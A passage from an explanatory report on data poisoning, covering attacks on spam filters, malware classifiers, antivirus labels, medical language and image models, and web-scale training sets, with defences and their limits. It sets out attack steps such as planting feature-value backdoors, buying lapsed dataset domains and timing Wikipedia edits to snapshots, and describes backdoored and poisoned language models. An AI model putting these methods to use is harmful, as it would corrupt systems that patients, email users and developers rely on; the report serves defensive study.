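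Suppose a mailbox holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a colleague's surname appears in 20 legitimate messages and one spam message. The surname's raw spam score is about 0.05. An attacker then sends 101 spam messages containing the surname, and its score rises to 0.83. If those messages also contain a common word that had appeared in 2,000 legitimate and 200 spam messages, that word's score rises only from 0.09 to 0.13. A small number of attack messages can therefore make rare words count as signs of spam instead of legitimate mail, and an attacker who doesn't know which rare words matter can include a whole dictionary.

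Nelson and colleagues tested this dictionary attack on a public collection of messages based on Enron's email. Their most effective practical version put the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups into each attack message. When attack messages made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, though the paper does not specify whether this includes mail marked "unsure". At 2%, the attack messages contained 6.4 times as many words as the rest of the training data, so a check on message length might have exposed them.

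A targeted version, the focused attack, needs far fewer words. A contractor who wants to stop a client from receiving rival bids could send spam containing the competitors' names and products. In a test with only 20 target emails, an attacker who added 300 messages to a 5,000-message mailbox could change the filter's classification of 60% of the targets by guessing 30% of the words in each.

### Rejecting messages that lower accuracy

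Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. To check a new message, the filter's owner draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages from the existing mail. The owner trains one filter on the 20 messages and another on those 20 plus the new message, then compares their errors on the test messages. The owner does this five times, with a new draw each time, and discards the new message if it causes too many extra errors on average.

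Every dictionary attack message caused the filter to misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while ordinary spam messages caused at most 4.4 more errors. A cut-off between these values caught all the attack messages without rejecting any ordinary spam. However, the experiment tested only 120 ordinary spam messages and seven kinds of attack message, and training on only 20 messages magnified the influence of each new one.

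RONI failed against the focused attack. This attack targets an email that has not yet arrived, so the damage may not show up in the test messages. A second defence reset the filter's cut-offs after each retraining to allow for a general rise in scores. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder during a dictionary attack, but the filter then marked almost all real spam as "unsure".

### A backdoor made from harmless files

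Severi and colleagues used correctly labelled files to make a classifier miss malware. Their trigger is a combination of feature values, and the attacker plants it in four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature influences a classifier. Severi and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides responsibility for a model's decision among its input features.
2. Choose a few features and a value for each.
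3. Alter harmless programs to have those values, and upload them. Antivirus engines correctly label them harmless.
4. After security companies have retrained their classifiers, alter malware in the same way and release it.

The classifier learns to associate the combination of feature values with harmless software. One method used by Severi and colleagues takes the most influential features and gives each a rare value, so that few genuine files contradict the poisoned ones. A stealthier method starts with the feature value that most strongly suggests harmless software, keeps only the files that have it, and repeats the search among them. The resulting combination already occurs in real harmless programs.

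Most of the tests used EMBER, a public dataset of Windows programs with 600,000 labelled training files, half of them malicious. The targets were LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, and a four-layer neural network. In the first tests, the attacker could set any feature to any value found in the harmless training files. When 1% of the training files (6,000) were poisoned with an eight-feature trigger, LightGBM detected less than 3% of the malware that the clean model had caught before the trigger was added. Accuracy on files without the trigger changed by less than 0.1% on average. The neural network needed a larger trigger, and it detected about 5% when the trigger had 32 features.

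Attackers can change only some features of a real program. EMBER has 2,351 features, but most are hashes, which are scrambled summaries that an attacker cannot easily set to a chosen value. Severi and colleagues found 17 features that their tool could change independently in working Windows programs. In a sandbox, an isolated system for observing programs, all the successfully altered harmless programs still counted as harmless, and 61–66% of the altered malware still worked.

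The table gives results for this more realistic attacker at the same 1% poisoning rate, using malware that the clean models always detected. The defence is an isolation forest, an algorithm that flags files that are easy to separate from the rest. Severi and colleagues ran it on the 32 most influential features and removed the flagged files before retraining.

| Model and trigger | Triggered malware detected | Detected after cleaning | Poisoned files removed, out of 6,000 | Clean harmless files removed |
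|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, rare values | 59% | 99% | 6,000 | 11,184 |
| LightGBM, combination from real files | 83% | 84% | 204 | 8,927 |
| Neural network, rare values | 41% | over 99% | 6,000 | 14,512 |
| Neural network, combination from real files | 85% | 80% | 175 | 13,289 |

Cleaning stopped the stronger trigger but also removed a few percent of the harmless files, and it barely affected the stealthier trigger. The stealthier trigger let only about one malicious file in six through, but that may still be worthwhile for a criminal who releases thousands. The isolation forest's performance also depended on the choice of features, and it found only about 1% of the poisoned files when it used all of them. Two other cleaning methods were less precise, removing between 45,000 and 138,000 harmless files while leaving many poisoned ones behind.

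The attack also worked on other file types. At a 1.5% poisoning rate, a classifier for PDF documents detected 21% of triggered malware on average, and at 2%, a classifier for Android apps detected 43%. An attacker who had only a fifth of the EMBER training data and had to practise on a different model did much less damage. Using the stealthier trigger, this attacker lowered LightGBM's detection rate by about 11% at a 1% poisoning rate and 40% at 4%. For a company with 100 million training files, 1% would be a million altered programs. The experiments did not establish whether an attacker would need the same share of a larger dataset or only a similar number of files.

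### Tricking the antivirus engines that supply the labels

Severi and colleagues assumed that an attacker could not control the labels, because several independent antivirus engines produce them. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*, found a way to manipulate those labels. Many engines search for signatures, which are patterns copied from known malware. If an attacker puts a tiny known malicious file inside a harmless app, these engines flag the whole app even though the file never runs.

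Lan and colleagues hid malicious files in harmless Android apps, in a folder for images and layouts that common feature extractors ignore. A classifier trained on these apps would therefore learn to associate a harmless app's features with the label "malware". The researchers uploaded 160 such apps to VirusTotal, where antivirus engines flagged every one. On average, 13 of 62 engines flagged each app. No engine flagged any of the 20,284 apps that the researchers had unpacked and rebuilt without adding a malicious file. VirusTotal deleted the 160 apps at the researchers' request.

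To avoid polluting real training data, the researchers simulated the next stage with about 40,000 apps, half of them malicious. In the availability attack, they mislabelled random harmless apps. With a neural network set to catch 95% of malware, the false-positive rate (the share of harmless apps wrongly flagged) rose from 2.1% to 2.8% at a 1% poisoning rate, and to 11.1% at 10%. A classifier built from decision trees was less affected, and its false-positive rate rose from 0.6% to 1.4% at 10% poisoning.

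In the targeted attack, Lan and colleagues tried to make classifiers flag the genuine TikTok app as malware. They added five slightly different versions of the app's features to the training data, all labelled as malware. These made up 0.015% of the data. The table shows how often the attack succeeded when they set the classifier to different false-positive rates.

| Features and model | TikTok flagged, 1% false positives allowed | TikTok flagged, 0.1% allowed |
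|---|---|---|
| Permissions, calls and addresses; linear classifier | 100% | 0% |
| Same features; boosted decision trees | 100% | 0% |
| Same features; neural network | 80% | 60% |
| Sequences of API calls (requests to ready-made software functions); random forest | 100% | 90% |
| Structure of the app's function calls; random forest | 100% | 80% |

The classifiers detected other malware about as well as before. A stricter setting protected TikTok in two cases but also made the classifiers miss more malware.

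Lan and colleagues also tried a cleaning method that removes a training file when its label disagrees with those of its nearest neighbours. With 100 poisoned versions of TikTok in the data, the method rarely helped at the 1% setting, because the versions were one another's neighbours and shared the same wrong label. At the 0.1% setting, it sometimes stopped the attack but greatly reduced malware detection, which fell from 63% to 15% for the random forest that used the structure of function calls.

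Attackers can also try to get malware labelled as harmless. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes a method that can cause either kind of mislabelling, by adding malware-like material to harmless files or by rewriting the bytes in malware that antivirus engines react to. With labels from 13 antivirus products, the method had an average success rate of 92% while poisoning 0.06% of the data per target. The F1 score, a single measure that reflects both missed malware and false alarms, fell by at most 0.15 points on clean files. The strongest of six defences reduced the success rate only to 82%.

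*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) measured the effect of mislabelling files designed to evade a malware classifier. When these mislabelled files made up 0.5% of the training data, the evasion rate against the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. The experiment assumed that the false labels were already in place, but the work on antivirus labels suggests how an outsider might introduce them.

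### Cleaning with a few confirmed examples

Harmless software is so varied that an unusual file is often just unusual. A defender who has confirmed some poisoned files can look for others like them instead of treating every oddity as suspicious. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, developed a cleaning method based on this idea. Investigators verify a small number of examples as clean or poisoned, and the method scores every other training example x by its similarity to them:

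score(x) = Σ gⱼ · exp(τ · sim(x, vⱼ)) / Σ exp(τ · sim(x, vⱼ))

Here vⱼ is a verified example, gⱼ is 1 if it is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and sim measures the similarity between two examples. The score is a weighted average of the verdicts on similar examples, and a larger τ gives the closest matches more weight. The similarity measure comes from a neural network trained on a separate dataset, so the method doesn't have to learn a new classifier from a few examples.

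On a standard image dataset with 500 poisoned examples, SAGE detected at least 480 in every test of attacks that used no trigger. It kept the attack success rate at or below 5% and discarded less than 2% of the training data. Han and colleagues tested only images, and a version for malware would need a different measure of similarity and some confirmed poisoned examples to start from. Those examples may be hard to obtain, because in a study that Han and colleagues cite, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned examples whose labels were correct.

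Network intrusion detectors, which look for abnormal traffic, face a similar problem. Severi and colleagues cite an older cleaning method that trains many small models on separate portions of the traffic and uses their votes to decide what to remove. Nelson and colleagues describe an attack on Autograph, a system that writes rules for blocking computer worms. The attacker first behaves suspiciously enough that Autograph analyzes the attacker's traffic, then sends traffic that resembles legitimate use. As a result, Autograph's new rules block legitimate traffic too.

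### Who bears the errors

When a classifier labels a malicious file harmless, the accuracy error is also a security failure. A backdoor can let most of an attacker's new malware through while barely changing accuracy on files without the backdoor's trigger. The experiments measured only the classifiers' decisions, not infections or stolen data. The damage also depends on other defences. According to Severi and colleagues, these classifiers are often the first of several layers of protection.

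The experiments showed that poisoning can make a filter reject a chosen email or app, but the consequences for the sender or developer are inferred. Lan and colleagues suggest that users would hesitate to download a flagged app and that a government could use the method to censor software. They did not measure lost downloads or revenue.

None of these studies compared error rates between social groups, so they provide no direct evidence of discrimination. An attacker could fill spam with the vocabulary of one profession or community, and the filter would then probably flag legitimate mail from its members most often. An operator could detect this effect with the fairness measures used for loan models only if they could tell which messages came from that group.

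### Attempts against working filters

Spammers have tried to poison Gmail's filter through its users' feedback. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reported that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein led Google's anti-abuse research team, so the post is good evidence that the attacks took place. It is not evidence that they succeeded, because it gives no figures for how much spam got through as a result.

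Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples any one user or group can contribute. Before replacing a filter, an operator can run the old and new versions on the same traffic and compare their decisions. The new version should also have to pass a test on a fixed, carefully chosen set of attacks and normal content. Unlike RONI, these two checks don't require retraining for every message. They could still miss a backdoor if neither the traffic nor the test set contained its trigger.

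The evidence for a second case is thinner. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists "VirusTotal Poisoning" as an incident from 2020. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had uploaded many samples within a short time, all with the same compile time and 74–98% similar code. The researchers concluded that the uploader had used a program called metame to make variants of one original file. Some variants would not run but were still labelled as ransomware.

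The ATLAS entry identifies no culprit and lists no references. An early draft, preserved in a copy of MITRE's files on Hack Liberty, adds that several vendors had begun to classify the uploaded files as ransomware, although most of them would not run. The draft lists poisoning machine-learning models as the final step, but it gives no measurements from any model and names no source beyond the McAfee team. The AI Vulnerability Database's entry, AVID (2023), repeats the ATLAS description and credits McAfee, so it is not independent confirmation. The uploads may have been an attempt to poison classifiers, but someone testing which variants antivirus engines would recognise could have left the same traces.

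## Medical models trained on false or mislabelled data

Medical models learn mainly from journals, health websites and hospital records, written by people who, unlike spammers, are not trying to deceive the model. An attacker therefore has to plant false articles in the training text or change the diagnoses recorded with the training images. Researchers have tried both, and the usual overall scores revealed little of the damage.

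### False articles in a language model's training text

Alber, Yang and colleagues published an experiment on medical language models in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They simulated an attack by planting false medical information in The Pile, a popular training dataset, according to a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). The Pile combines curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical literature, with unverified text from the web.

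The researchers chose 20 topics from each of three fields, general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. TechSpot reports that The Pile contained over 14 million references to these 60 topics, in about 4.5% of its documents. The researchers had the language model GPT-3.5 write false articles, replaced genuine text in copies of The Pile with them, and trained models on the copies. At first they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of the three fields. The resulting models gave more false information on the targeted topics and more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

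The researchers then tested a smaller amount of misinformation. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes their result for vaccines. When they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation, harmful content increased by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles, which cost US$5 to generate.

TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this dose. If both figures describe the same test and the 4.8% is in percentage points, an unpoisoned model would have given harmful answers a little over 2% of the time. If the 4.8% is a relative increase, the unpoisoned rate would have been almost 7%, and the attack would have made little practical difference. Carew, a reviewer for a medical newsletter, gives a p-value of 0.038, meaning that an effect at least this large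 would appear by chance about 4% of the time if the poison did nothing. Carew also considers the use of a single training dataset a significant limitation.

The researchers estimated that an attack on LLaMA 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. They kept the poisoning rate at 0.001%, so 20 times as much training text required 20 times as many articles. This estimate may be too high, because Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, conclude from a review of 41 studies that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data.

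Senior researcher Eric Oermann's team trained its own models on altered copies of The Pile, and its LLaMA 2 figures are only a cost estimate. NYU Langone Health, the hospital system where Oermann works, says the team injected misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but the other accounts contradict this.

A real attacker would have to get the articles into the dataset from outside. According to NYU Langone Health, an attacker could hide them in a web page's code, where human visitors would not see them, and time this to match the known schedules of programs that collect web text. One of the team's examples was a made-up study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. The researchers edited the dataset themselves, so the experiment does not show how many hidden articles would get through a developer's collection and filtering.

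Other researchers have damaged medical language models at later stages. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (*Nature Communications*, 2025) found that poisoned fine-tuning data could corrupt both open-source and proprietary models' advice on prevention, diagnosis and treatment. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes a form of model poisoning that needs no false documents. Changing 1.1% of a model's weights inserted incorrect biomedical facts without reducing its performance on other biomedical tasks.

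### Why medical benchmarks missed the damage

Alber and colleagues found that their poisoned models scored about as well as unpoisoned ones on all five medical benchmarks they used. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, and a broad one has few questions on any single topic, so a model could give dangerous advice about one vaccine and lose almost no marks.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, separated the effect of false facts from the effect of extra training. They trained one copy of a model on text containing a false fact and another on matching text with the true fact, once for capital cities and once for the spleen. They then tested the models on 14,042 questions from a general-knowledge benchmark. The poisoned models scored only 0.31 and 0.21 points lower than the truthfully trained ones, but 4.4 and 8.0 points lower than the original model. Most of the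 decline therefore came from forgetting caused by the extra training, which a comparison with the original model alone would have wrongly attributed to the false facts.

Asking directly about a suspect fact is a better test, but it can also mislead. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and then tested them with direct questions and a guessing game. In the game, a program with fixed rules asked the model seven yes-or-no questions to find a country's capital among eight cities, and picked a city from the answers. On direct questions, the models preferred the false capital 95.8–100% of the time. In the game, training on false statements increased the choice of the false capital by only 1.7–14.4 percentage points, but it lowered accuracy by 3.3–26.4 points because the models' muddled answers often led the program to a third city.

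Poisoning sometimes changed a model's decisions without changing its direct answers. In one small model trained on fewer false statements, poisoning changed 63 game decisions from the true capital to the false one. For 26 of these decisions, the model still preferred the country's true capital when asked directly. Further training on true statements restored the direct answers but not the decisions. If the same happens with medical facts, a model could state a drug's maximum dose correctly and still recommend too much of it.

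False content can also appear in answers to open-ended requests. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Claims of such arrests appeared in 15 of its 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the prompts did not mention arson. The claims appeared in seven of nine answers to requests for a public briefing. A comparable test of a medical model would include requests for patient leaflets and treatment summaries as well as exam answers.

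### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues tried to repair their poisoned models with different prompts and with instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning on example requests and answers, but neither worked. They proposed instead to check the models' answers against a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between concepts, such as a drug linked to a disease by the relation "treats". Their algorithm finds the medical terms in an answer and compares the phrases containing them with a validated biomedical graph. A check of this kind would, for example, flag a claim that an antibiotic cured a viral infection if the graph contained no such link.

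The researchers, quoted in Halfacree's *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, call these links "hard-coded relationships". The check therefore does not rely on a second language model that might have learned the same falsehoods. According to NYU Langone Health, it runs in near-real time on consumer hardware and works with any model. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models.

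Sensitivity does not measure false alarms. Suppose a poisoned model gives 1,000 answers, 70 of them harmful. The check would catch about 64 and miss about six. If it also wrongly flagged 10% of the 930 sound answers, a rate chosen only for illustration, clinicians would get 93 false alarms alongside about 64 correct ones. They might then begin to ignore the warnings.

The graph also has to be correct and up to date. TechSpot notes that even PubMed contains outdated treatments. A graph built from old literature might accept a treatment that doctors have abandoned and reject a new one that works. An answer that leaves out an important warning would also be hard to catch, because it may contain no false claim to look up.

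### Pneumonia labels changed for chosen patients

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) poisoned the labels of an image classifier, using 26,684 chest X-rays from a pneumonia-detection competition run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Each experiment targeted one of 17 groups: men, women, five age bands, and the ten combinations of sex and age. They changed between 5% and 100% of the group's pneumonia labels to "no finding" without altering the images. They poisoned the training data and the validation data, which developers use to monitor training, but kept the test data clean.

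An attacker could do this with access only to the table of labels, and might not have to change many. On average, 1,071 of the 18,507 training images were of patients aged 0–20. Since only some of these patients had pneumonia, changing every positive label in the group would affect less than 6% of the dataset.

The attack increased the share of pneumonia cases that the model missed among young patients, with no significant change in its overall performance. When the attacker had changed half of the group's positive labels, the model's miss rate for young patients was still four points lower than its overall miss rate. When the attacker had changed 75% of them, it was five points higher. At some level in between, the two rates were equal, so an auditor looking for a gap between groups would have found none, even though the model missed more cases among young patients than a clean model would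 have. An auditor could discover this only by comparing the group's miss rate with its rate before the attack.

Kulkarni and colleagues call the attack "undetectable", a claim that is more convincing for small groups than for large ones. Women made up 41% of the test images. If they also made up 41% of the pneumonia cases, a ten-point rise in their miss rate would raise the overall miss rate by about four points. The researchers trained only five models for each setting, so a real change in the overall rate could fail to reach statistical significance.

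To compare groups, Kulkarni and colleagues fitted a curve to the difference between the group's miss rate and the overall rate:

difference ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−α − νr))

Here r is the share of positive labels changed, α sets the starting level, and ν is the group's vulnerability score. A positive ν means the group's results get worse relative to the overall results as r increases. The curve stays between 0 and 1, but the real difference can be negative, so ν is more useful for ranking groups than for measuring harm. The table shows the scores on the RSNA test data and on two larger X-ray collections from elsewhere.

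| Targeted group | RSNA | CheXpert | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 3.91 | 3.18 | 3.12 |
| Men | 3.59 | 3.10 | 3.40 |
| Age 0–20 | 3.85 | −0.87 | −0.08 |
| Age 20–40 | 3.11 | 2.03 | 1.48 |
| Age 40–60 | 0.94 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| Age 60–80 | 2.54 | 2.45 | 2.41 |

Most of the bias carried over to the new collections, except in the youngest group, because CheXpert and MIMIC contain no children. A hospital that tested the model only on adults would also have missed the damage to children.

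### Why some groups are more exposed

Whether small groups appear more vulnerable depends on the measure. Kulkarni and colleagues tried two vulnerability scores that they did not adopt, and both were strongly associated with small group size, with rank correlations of −0.87 and −0.89. The score they chose had a weak correlation in the opposite direction (0.34), which was not statistically significant. They preferred it because it also identified other groups that an attack affected. For example, changing the labels of males aged 0–20 also harmed females of the same age.

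The difference between the sexes also depended on the type of model. Women were more vulnerable than men in the main model but less vulnerable in the two other neural networks that Kulkarni and colleagues tested. In all three networks, however, the youngest group was the most vulnerable and the 40–60 age group was the least vulnerable.

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, offer an explanation based on how easily a model can recognise a patient's group from an image. They split the prediction into one part for each group:

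p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) · p(a | x)

Here x is the image, y is the diagnosis, a is the group, and p(a | x) is the probability that the patient belongs to group a, given the image. If the image clearly reveals the group, the model can learn a separate rule for that group, and false labels corrupt that rule. Otherwise the model must use the same mixture of rules for everyone, and correct labels from other patients partly offset the false ones.

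Jones and Glocker tested the effect of mislabelling one patient group's images on 11 combinations of a medical image dataset and a patient characteristic. They measured how well a classifier could recognise the group using AUC, a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in one set of chest X-rays. They then changed 25% of one group's positive labels to negative. Where the AUC was below 0.9, they found no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above that level, the mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy as the AUC rose. Age, sex and race all had AUCs above 0.9 in chest X-rays, so these images are particularly suitable for an attack on one group.

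Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied group size and recognisability together in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*. They trained models to identify dense breast tissue in mammograms and grouped the images by scanner manufacturer, which a classifier could recognise perfectly. For comparison, they divided the images at random into three groups that no classifier could tell apart. In one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the lower of two dense-tissue categories as not dense. The table gives the true-positive rate for the mislabelled group, measured against correct labels.

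| Mislabelled group | Clean training labels | False training labels, cut-off set with clean labels | False training labels, cut-off set with false labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random third of images | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |
| Fujifilm, 2.7% of images | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE, 8.3% of images | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic, 89.0% of images | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |

The cut-off is the score above which the model calls tissue dense. Stanley and colleagues set it so that 10% of the validation images labelled "not dense" would produce a false alarm. If some of those labels are false, correct detections count as false alarms, and the developer raises the cut-off to remove them. For the Hologic images, this reduced the share of dense cases the model found from 90% to 52%. A clean validation set prevented most of that drop, but it did not correct the results for the two smaller scanner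 groups, because the model had learned a faulty rule for their images.

Removing information about a group might therefore protect that group. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) tested this on lung scans that another model had summarised as 1,408 numbers each, altering the numbers to remove information about the patient's sex. A simple classifier identified sex with 99.4% accuracy from the original numbers and 64.7% from the altered ones. The researchers then flipped up to 100% of the lung-cancer labels for one sex. The gap in true-positive rates between the sexes approached its maximum of 1 with the original numbers, but with the altered numbers it stayed at or below 0.046 when men were the target.

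The model could have missed more cancers in both sexes and still shown only a small gap between them. When groups are hard to tell apart, errors can spread to everyone, as they did in Stanley and colleagues' random thirds when the cut-off came from false labels. Zheng and colleagues' study shares an author with *Hidden in Plain Sight*, so it is not a fully independent replication. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) found that how strongly a model encodes characteristics such as race and sex does not reliably predict how fairly it treats the groups.

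### Tests that would reveal each kind of damage

False text about vaccines misleads anyone who asks about them, whatever their patient group, so splitting a benchmark's results by group would not reveal it. Changed pneumonia labels harm one population, and general questions about pneumonia would not reveal that harm. The distinction between harm by topic and harm by group is not absolute, because false text about pregnancy would mostly harm women, and Alber and colleagues' models also became less reliable on topics that the false text did not target.

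| Damage | Tests likely to miss it | Tests that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False text on a medical topic | Broad medical benchmarks | Questions and realistic tasks on that topic, with answers checked against trusted sources |
| Changed diagnoses for one group | Overall accuracy, or tests that use labels from the poisoned source | The group's miss rate on independently confirmed diagnoses, compared with its rate under a clean model |
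| Backdoor in an image classifier | Any test on images without the trigger | Tests on images with the trigger, if the tester can find or reconstruct it |

Testing for false text is difficult because the tester has to guess the topic. There are fewer patient groups than possible topics, but the tester needs to know which patients belong to each group, and Kulkarni and colleagues warn that many datasets lack this information. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026), a study of rare findings on chest X-rays, recommends reporting each group's number of cases and missed diagnoses, the uncertainty of the results, and the rule for choosing the cut-off. Without the number of cases, a reader cannot tell whether a high miss rate is based on three patients or hundreds.

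Even a clear gap between groups would not prove that anyone had attacked the model. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* found that models trained on three large public datasets missed disease more often in female, Black, Hispanic, younger and poorer patients, without any attack. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that radiologists review cases where a new version of a model disagrees with older versions about particular groups. This could distinguish a sudden change from a long-standing bias, but nobody has validated it in a clinic.

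In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor attack on medical image models. The attack leaves the main model unchanged and corrupts a learned prompt, a small set of numbers that adapts the model to a task. Faint noise added to an image then triggers the attacker's chosen diagnosis. In earlier work, this attack succeeded over 90% of the time while accuracy on clean images held up, so accuracy tests on clean images would not reveal the backdoor. Khan and colleagues found that a corrupted prompt could also work on a different medical model, though this varied with the models and datasets. Their repair method trains a new prompt on a small clean dataset and pushes it away from the corrupted one. This reduced the backdoor's effect more consistently than blurring or compressing the images.

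### From the laboratory to the clinic

None of these experiments involved a system in clinical use. Abtahi and colleagues describe eight ways in which someone might poison health-care AI, including a hospital insider who makes a model miss pneumonia in one demographic group. They estimate that this attack would take 6 to 12 months to discover. They call the scenarios projections, "not documented incidents", and rate their confidence as medium for five of them and low for the other three.

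The closest evidence from deployed systems comes from public chatbots. In 2024, scientists posted research about bixonimania, an eye condition they had invented. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* notes that they also made up the authors and the funding, which supposedly came from the University of Fellowship of the Ring. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that chatbots later described the disease as real. These were general chatbots, not clinical tools, and a chatbot can find such a paper through a live web search without having trained on it.

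Retrieving poisoned documents can also mislead a medical model trained on clean data. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 89.6% accuracy on true-or-false questions about a set of chest X-rays when it retrieved clean documents. With poisoned documents, its accuracy fell to 78–80%, depending on the search method. A hospital could fix this by removing the poisoned documents.

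Wrong answers from a clinical model are weak evidence of poisoning, because language models also make things up when nobody has tampered with their training data. Tangermann cites a *New York Times* report that a tool in MyChart, a platform that drafts doctors' replies to patients, regularly made up entries about patients. To attribute such errors to poisoning, an investigator would need to find the false material in the training data and, ideally, show that a model trained without it doesn't make the same mistakes.

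## Language models poisoned through text on the web

The researchers who planted false medical articles edited the training data themselves. An outsider can't do that, but developers collect much of their text and many of their images from websites that outsiders can buy or edit. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out two ways to exploit this and estimated how much of each dataset an attacker could control.

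### Lapsed domains and well-timed edits

The first attack targets image datasets released as lists of web addresses with captions. An attacker buys a listed domain that has lapsed and replaces its images. People who later download the dataset get the new images with the original captions. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and later users find different content at the same address.

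In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, 0.71% of the data came from expired domains. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the list, about 40,000 images, by buying some of those domains for $60. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domains from each dataset they studied, served an error message instead of images, and logged the requests. They counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The attack made the model give a chosen image the wrong label in 60% of attempts. A variant meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless image worked over 90% of the time. They searched two datasets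 for signs that someone had already bought domains for this purpose and found none.

Carlini and colleagues' second method uses Wikipedia. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, which keep any vandalism present when an article is copied. At the time of the study, the snapshot software copied English Wikipedia twice a month in a fixed order, so an attacker could usually predict when an article would be copied to within about half an hour. The researchers estimated from past edits that an attacker could get malicious changes into 6.5% of English articles, though edit limits and bans would reduce that share in practice. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the estimate for the most exposed edition was 25.3% of articles.

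Six of the image datasets have since added cryptographic hashes, which are codes computed from each file that change if the file is altered. Carlini and colleagues added a hash check to the most popular download tool. The check stops split-view poisoning but also rejects images that a site has only resized or compressed. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three datasets published after the first version of the paper came without hashes.

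For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommended copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day so that it could include volunteers' corrections. They estimated that a one-day wait would catch 90% of the edits that volunteers eventually revert, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues reported no change to the snapshots.

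### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training dataset. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore studied a route that reaches many more sites, the comment section. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted short questions and answers into saved pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and then ran the pages through Dolma 3's filters. They multiplied three probabilities:

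P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

To get 250 poisoned pages into the final dataset, an attacker would have to try posting comments on about 190,000 pages, most of which would have no comment section. If the attacker's software skipped those pages and every remaining site accepted the comment, about 6,300 attempts would be enough. Sites that require a login or block automated posting would raise that number.

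Whether the poisoning works depends on the text and on how the attacker places it. Placing it in advertisements did not work, because their text does not appear in what is extracted from the pages. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's opinions.

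### The 250-document experiment

The figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a certain percentage of the training data. Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned documents mattered instead.

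Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and twice that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training text and ran each setup three times with different random settings, for a total of 72 models.

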